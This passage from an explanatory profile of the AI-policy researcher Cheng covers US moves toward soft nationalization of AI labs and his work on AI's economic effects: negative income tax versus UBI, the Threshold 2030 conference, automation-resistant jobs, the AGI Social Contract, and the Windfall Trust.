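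The courts have split over the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

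The Pentagon wanted control over military uses of AI, which fits the forecast. But Cheng and Katzke expected the government to draw companies closer through contracts, security clearances and board seats, and their forecast did not include punishing a company by shutting it out.

**Public ownership.** In June, President Trump raised the idea of a federal "partnership" that would give the public a share of the major AI companies, according to the Cato Institute (2026). OpenAI then suggested that it and other leading labs each give the government about 5 percent of their stock, according to a Financial Times report cited in scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake*. These proposals resemble the minority stake on the 2024 list, but their stated purpose was to share AI's profits with the public. Cheng and Katzke had expected security to be the main reason for intervention.

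Some people expected the government to go much further. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50 percent public ownership of AI companies, and that Alex Karp, the head of the defense-software company Palantir, said he had been warning technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized."

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written that June, reached nearly the same conclusion as Cheng and Katzke. It also used the term "soft nationalization", which it described as already underway, and it saw a full takeover as an option only in a crisis. But it predicted that control would grow mainly through improvised responses to emergencies, which fits June 2026 better than the orderly escalation in the 2024 scenarios.

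Events so far partly support both sides of the exchange with Akash. Once officials became alarmed about a model, they acted within days and without a settled legal process, as he had predicted. But officials also got what they wanted without owning the company, as the authors had replied. Neither Akash's nor Aschenbrenner's prediction has been fully tested, because both described a government convinced that superintelligence was close, and the alarm in June was about hacking.

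## Research on AI and the economy, and the Windfall Trust

Cheng began writing about AI's economic effects in May 2024, three months before the soft nationalization report. His first piece on the subject was a personal post, which he said did not represent Convergence.

### Basic income and negative income tax

Many people who expect AI to eliminate jobs support a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whatever they earn. In *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI* (2024), Cheng shared their aim but thought most of them really wanted a negative income tax. Under this tax, people who earn less than a set amount receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it, and the payment shrinks as their income rises.

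A negative income tax and a UBI can leave people with the same amount of money. In his cost estimate, Cheng used a full payment of $12,000 a year and a negative income tax that runs out at an income of $50,000. With those figures, the payment falls by 24 cents for each dollar earned, so a person earning $25,000 receives $6,000. Under a UBI, the same person would receive the whole $12,000, but the government could recover part of the cost with an extra 24 percent tax on everyone's first $50,000 of earnings. That tax would take back $6,000, leaving the person with the same $6,000 gain. For anyone earning $50,000 or more, the extra tax would cancel out the payment.

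Cheng calculated that a universal basic income (UBI) of $12,000 for each of 330 million Americans would cost $3.96 trillion a year, while a negative income tax would cost roughly $650 billion. He considered the negative income tax more realistic because Congress would not have to rebuild the whole tax system or abolish existing welfare programs. Using those programs' budgets to pay for a UBI would also move money from unemployed people to people with jobs.

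The comparison exaggerates the saving. As one reader pointed out, the two systems are essentially equivalent. If they leave everyone with the same income, they also cost the government the same once it has collected the extra tax. A UBI pays out more money and takes more back. The $650 billion estimate is also based on the 2024 economy, when about a third of households earned less than $50,000. If AI left everyone in that third with no earnings, the cost would double, and it would rise further if more people fell below the threshold.

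The United States already has a limited negative income tax, the Earned Income Tax Credit, which began in 1975. Cheng proposed making it more generous to people without children, who could receive at most $600 in 2023, compared with $7,430 for a family with three or more children. He also wanted it to cover the unemployed. He called these changes relatively minor, but covering the unemployed would be a major political step. As he acknowledged, the credit is popular largely because only people who work can get it.

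Cheng described his knowledge of economic theory as only adequate, and the post contains some mistakes. He writes that a UBI would increase the $6.1 trillion federal budget by about 40 percent, but by his own figures the increase would be 65 percent. He also attributes President Nixon's 1960s plan for a negative income tax to President Reagan. Cheng promised a second part on making multinational companies pay more tax, but it was not in his list of posts as of the end of 2025.

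*Economic Policy for AGI*, a later paper from Google DeepMind, supported his main recommendation. It used an automated method to assess 24 labor, welfare and tax policies, and recommended a strategy built around a negative income tax.

### The Threshold 2030 conference

On October 30 and 31, 2024, Convergence and the forecasting platform Metaculus brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters to Boston for a conference called Threshold 2030. The Future of Life Institute paid for it. The participants came from organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, MIT, Stanford, the OECD and the United Nations. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, describe three levels of AI ability that the participants had to imagine for 2030:

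- AI resembles the language models of 2024 but is more capable, and it still mostly waits for instructions.
- AI outperforms people on 95 percent of well-defined tasks, but is worse at combining tasks and dealing with people.
- AI outperforms people at all cognitive work and could take over nearly any job.

On the first day, participants wrote about the society that might result from each. Their projections for the third included 40 percent unemployment and governments paying a basic income. On the second day, five groups drew diagrams linking measurable factors, such as the length of clinical trials, to outcomes such as productivity and inequality. The group working on developing countries warned that AI would lead richer countries to buy fewer goods and services from them, an argument Cheng took up a year later.

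The participants' actual expectations for 2030 were much less dramatic. They predicted 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians and a 2 percent increase in global unemployment. They expected the share of national income that goes to workers to stay about the same.

The two sets of results are compatible because the written scenarios explored what would follow if AI became extremely capable, while the forecasts also reflected how likely participants thought this was by 2030. Since the forecasts depend partly on that likelihood, they only weakly support the report's conclusion that AI will spread slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly. Several of the written scenarios described slow adoption, but participants were imagining possible futures rather than predicting them.

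The conference's thirty participants were invited, and some came from the host organizations, so they cannot represent economists in general. The conference was better suited to finding questions than to answering them, and participants produced more than eighty questions that forecasters could use to track AI's economic effects. They also found plenty of research on what AI might do to the economy but very little on specific policies in response. Cheng tried to fill that gap at Convergence by guiding thirty fellows doing research on economic policy. He later said his priority was to drastically increase the number of people who study the subject.

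### Jobs that resist automation

Cheng's *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* (March 2025) describes six kinds of jobs that people might still do after AI could outperform them at all cognitive and physical work. It calls such systems "transformative AI", defining the term by ability, whereas Convergence usually defined it by effects on society. Cheng wanted to challenge both the claim that no work would be left for people and economists' common assumption that AI would mainly help workers do their jobs.

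| Kind of job | Examples | Why it resists automation | What Cheng expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent communicators | Software developers, project managers | They learn what customers and managers want, often in person, and explain it to the AI | An equivalent operation needs 40–80 percent fewer people, with few openings for beginners |
| Interpersonal specialists | Therapists, nannies, primary school teachers | Clients value human empathy and distrust imitations of it | AI handles most online work, including perhaps 80–90 percent of therapy requests, but in-person work lasts much longer |
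| Decision arbiters | Judges, legislators, military commanders | People want other people to make the most important decisions | Automation is slow, and society reserves some posts for humans permanently |
| Authentic creatives | Singers, actors, writers of memoirs | Audiences care that a real person made the work | AI produces 95–99 percent of content, but human work gets a disproportionate share of attention and revenue |
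| Low-volume artisans | Violin makers, restoration specialists | The market is too small to justify building special robots | Results vary widely, and handmade goods may sell at a premium |
| Manual dexterity specialists | Plumbers, firefighters, surgeons | Robots that can do such varied work cost more than people | Automation speeds up once robots become cheaper than workers, which could take decades |

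The percentages are guesses, and Cheng presented the article as a light thought exercise. Jobs in its categories would also survive for different reasons. Judges and singers could keep their work however capable AI became, because the public wants a human in the role, while plumbers would keep theirs only as long as robots were expensive. Intent communicators are the hardest category to reconcile with the article's premise that AI outperforms people at all cognitive work. Cheng suggested that an AI programmer might be unable to deal with a chief executive or take part in meetings, but an AI that capable could presumably do both.

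The article excludes jobs that survive only because of comparative advantage, a standard economic reason for expecting work to continue. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its owners may use it where it is most valuable and leave other tasks to people. This could preserve many more jobs than the six categories cover, though not necessarily at good wages. Wages are also a problem for the jobs in the table, since people who lose office jobs would compete for those jobs.

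### The AGI Social Contract

The conference's call for policy ideas led to the AGI Social Contract. In the opening essay, published in April 2025, Cheng argued that modern societies rest on a bargain in which people work and pay taxes in return for income, security and a stake in the economy. He wrote that earlier technology had mostly made workers more productive, but AGI could replace them across many professions at once, leaving them no similar jobs to move to.

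Workers would then have less bargaining power, because employers would need them less. Governments would also lose revenue, since income and payroll taxes supply 84 percent of federal revenue in the United States and corporate taxes only 9 percent. Cheng blamed these dangers on economic institutions rather than the technology, so he thought governments could prevent them through tax reform and stronger safety nets. He expected wealthy interests to resist, and thought the political debate would probably start only after a serious economic shock.

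The contributors included the economist Anton Korinek, Metaculus's chief executive Deger Turan, Iason Gabriel and Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Sam Manning of the research organization GovAI, and the policy writer Dean Ball. They planned essays on subjects including a revised global minimum tax for AI companies, help for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and limited legal rights for AI agents. Jacobs later co-wrote *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a July 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute that evaluates eleven policies.

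One reader objected that Cheng's account of a centuries-old bargain ignored slavery, indentured labor and violence against trade unions. Cheng agreed completely and said he was no expert on that history. The correction weakens his picture of a stable arrangement that AI would suddenly disrupt, but his argument about the future requires only that most people now depend on wages.

Other critics thought he had not taken AGI seriously enough. Some expected humans to lose control of it within a few years, which would make tax policy irrelevant. Another argued that in a vastly richer world, someone would surely give the tiny share of resources needed to end poverty. That may be true, but people would then depend on the generosity of whoever owned the AI, and Cheng wanted them to have economic security as part of the social contract.

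He returned to these ideas in his January 2026 podcast interview. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes, the interview covered policies that could keep workers empowered and a long-term vision in which economic security no longer depends on having a job. It also covered the gap between futurists and economists, which was one of the reasons for holding Threshold 2030.

### Superstar firms and poorer countries

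*A Plausible AI Economic Scenario*, which Cheng posted as a draft in October 2025, describes how the gains from AI could become concentrated. Four to six technology companies build the most advanced models. Competition then makes powerful AI almost free, and specialized companies use it to take over whole sectors such as transport or health care. Eventually, 10 to 20 "superstar firms" produce most of the new growth in each major region. A software company among them might earn billions of dollars with a couple of hundred employees.

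Cheng predicted a second "Engels' pause" rather than an economic collapse. The term, named after Friedrich Engels, refers to the period in the Industrial Revolution when output per person grew much faster than workers' wages. Cheng expected people with professional jobs to move into service and manual work, where the extra competition would push down pay.

The least certain step in the argument is that cheap AI would lead to a few dominant companies. If everyone has access to superhuman AI, new competitors should find it easier to challenge large companies. Cheng answered that big firms would still have advantages of scale, just as most online sales go through sites such as Amazon even though anyone can open an online shop. This is plausible for businesses that depend on large networks or expensive equipment, but less convincing for services that a small firm could run with the same AI.

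Cheng turned to poorer countries in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, published in AI Frontiers in December 2025. Many countries have grown richer by starting with simple exports made by cheap labor, learning new skills and moving on to more valuable products, a path economists call a development ladder. A garment worker who earns $3 a day can compete with an American who earns $150, even after shipping costs. South Korea's output per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020, not adjusted for inflation.

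Cheng described three ways AI could break this ladder. It could automate digital services, which some countries hoped would let them skip manufacturing. Kenya, for example, wants to create a million jobs over five years in outsourced business services such as call centers. AI could also make competitive factories too expensive for new entrants to build. And if export industries employed fewer people, fewer would learn skills they could take to other local businesses. Cheng suggested that these countries look for work that depends on local knowledge or physical presence, and develop sectors such as health care, education and tourism.

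Cheng's evidence is stronger for services than for manufacturing, where he admitted it was too early to point to concrete effects of AI. Factories had been employing fewer people per unit of output for two decades, so AI would speed up an existing trend. In 2026, the Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reported research that found jobs in developing countries are less exposed to AI than jobs in rich ones. Cheng's argument could still hold, because it concerns the export industries that help a country grow, which may employ only a small part of its workforce.

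### What economists expect

A survey of economists gives reason to doubt that the disruption is close. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent expected major advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in the share of Americans who have or want jobs, about as much as an aging population would cause. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 percent a year, slightly above standard projections. Even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only around 4 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026.

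These forecasts conflict with Cheng's expectation of "supercharged" growth more than with his worries about inequality. Workers could lose ground in an economy growing at 4 percent, or even 2.5 percent, if the owners of AI took most of the gains. His scenario also extends beyond 2030, and the survey closed before AI's later advances in 2026. But if the economists are right, governments have more time to prepare than his essays suggest.

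Early data from companies is also mixed. In the same brief, Windfall Trust reported that businesses that used AI most intensively had expanded their workforces by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar businesses that adopted it more slowly. The growth included early-career workers, but Windfall Trust cautioned that these businesses might simply be taking customers from competitors, so the figures do not show that AI increases employment overall. Economists have also become more willing to warn about AI. The brief describes a public letter on AI's economic risks and opportunities from nearly 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates and the prominent AI skeptic Daron Acemoglu.

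### The Windfall Trust

Cheng moved to the Windfall Trust between the spring of 2025 and that December, but he has not published an exact date.

The Windfall Trust began as a Future of Life Institute project to design a global fund. It grew out of the "windfall clause", a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing their profits if they became enormous, for example if a single company's profits reached 1 percent of world output. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, everyone on Earth would own a share of the fund, which would pay an income to the poorest people first. The institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024. Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Trust and a contributor to the AGI Social Contract, continued to argue for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*.

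Cheng had been skeptical of both parts of this idea in his 2024 post on basic income, writing that global redistribution was politically unrealistic and that he was not counting on voluntary generosity from AI companies. The Trust now concentrates on helping governments plan, which is closer to his view. The Trust's founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, spent two decades working on government and technology and was the founding executive director of the Centre for Public Impact in London, according to CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*.

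One of the Trust's main products is the Windfall Policy Atlas, an organized collection of proposals for dealing with AI's economic effects. The proposals range from help after sudden job losses to responses to a permanent decline in the value of human labor. The Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents it as a starting point for governments, most of which have no plan for large-scale job losses. The Atlas makes policies easier to find and compare, but a government would still have to work out which ones suited its country.

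Cheng also helped launch the AI Economics Brief, a newsletter published every two weeks. Its first issue discussed a theory that automation could arrive later than people expect but then spread faster, because AI saves little labor until it can do most steps of a job. If the theory is right, governments would have to prepare without waiting for gradual warning signs.

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a grant for the Trust's working groups on AI economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. Economists, policy experts and pollsters in these groups will examine taxes, jobs, welfare and competitiveness under different assumptions about AI. The Trust will also start an international group and publish the main conclusions. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 funded projects, which share $1 million in cash and up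 to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. It does not give the Trust's share, but an equal split of the cash would be about $71,000 each. The projects run for six months and will report results in 2027.

The grant creates a potential conflict of interest, since the groups will study taxes and other policies that could cost OpenAI money. The Trust's newsletter has criticized AI companies. *Brief #14* argued that OpenAI had used the wrong unit to measure how much work its AI did, and questioned whether Anthropic's proposals for displaced workers were a real commitment or "cheap talk". The working groups' published conclusions will be a better test of the Trust's independence.

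The same issue, from the summer of 2026, thanks Cheng for contributing. There is no public sign that he has changed jobs since.
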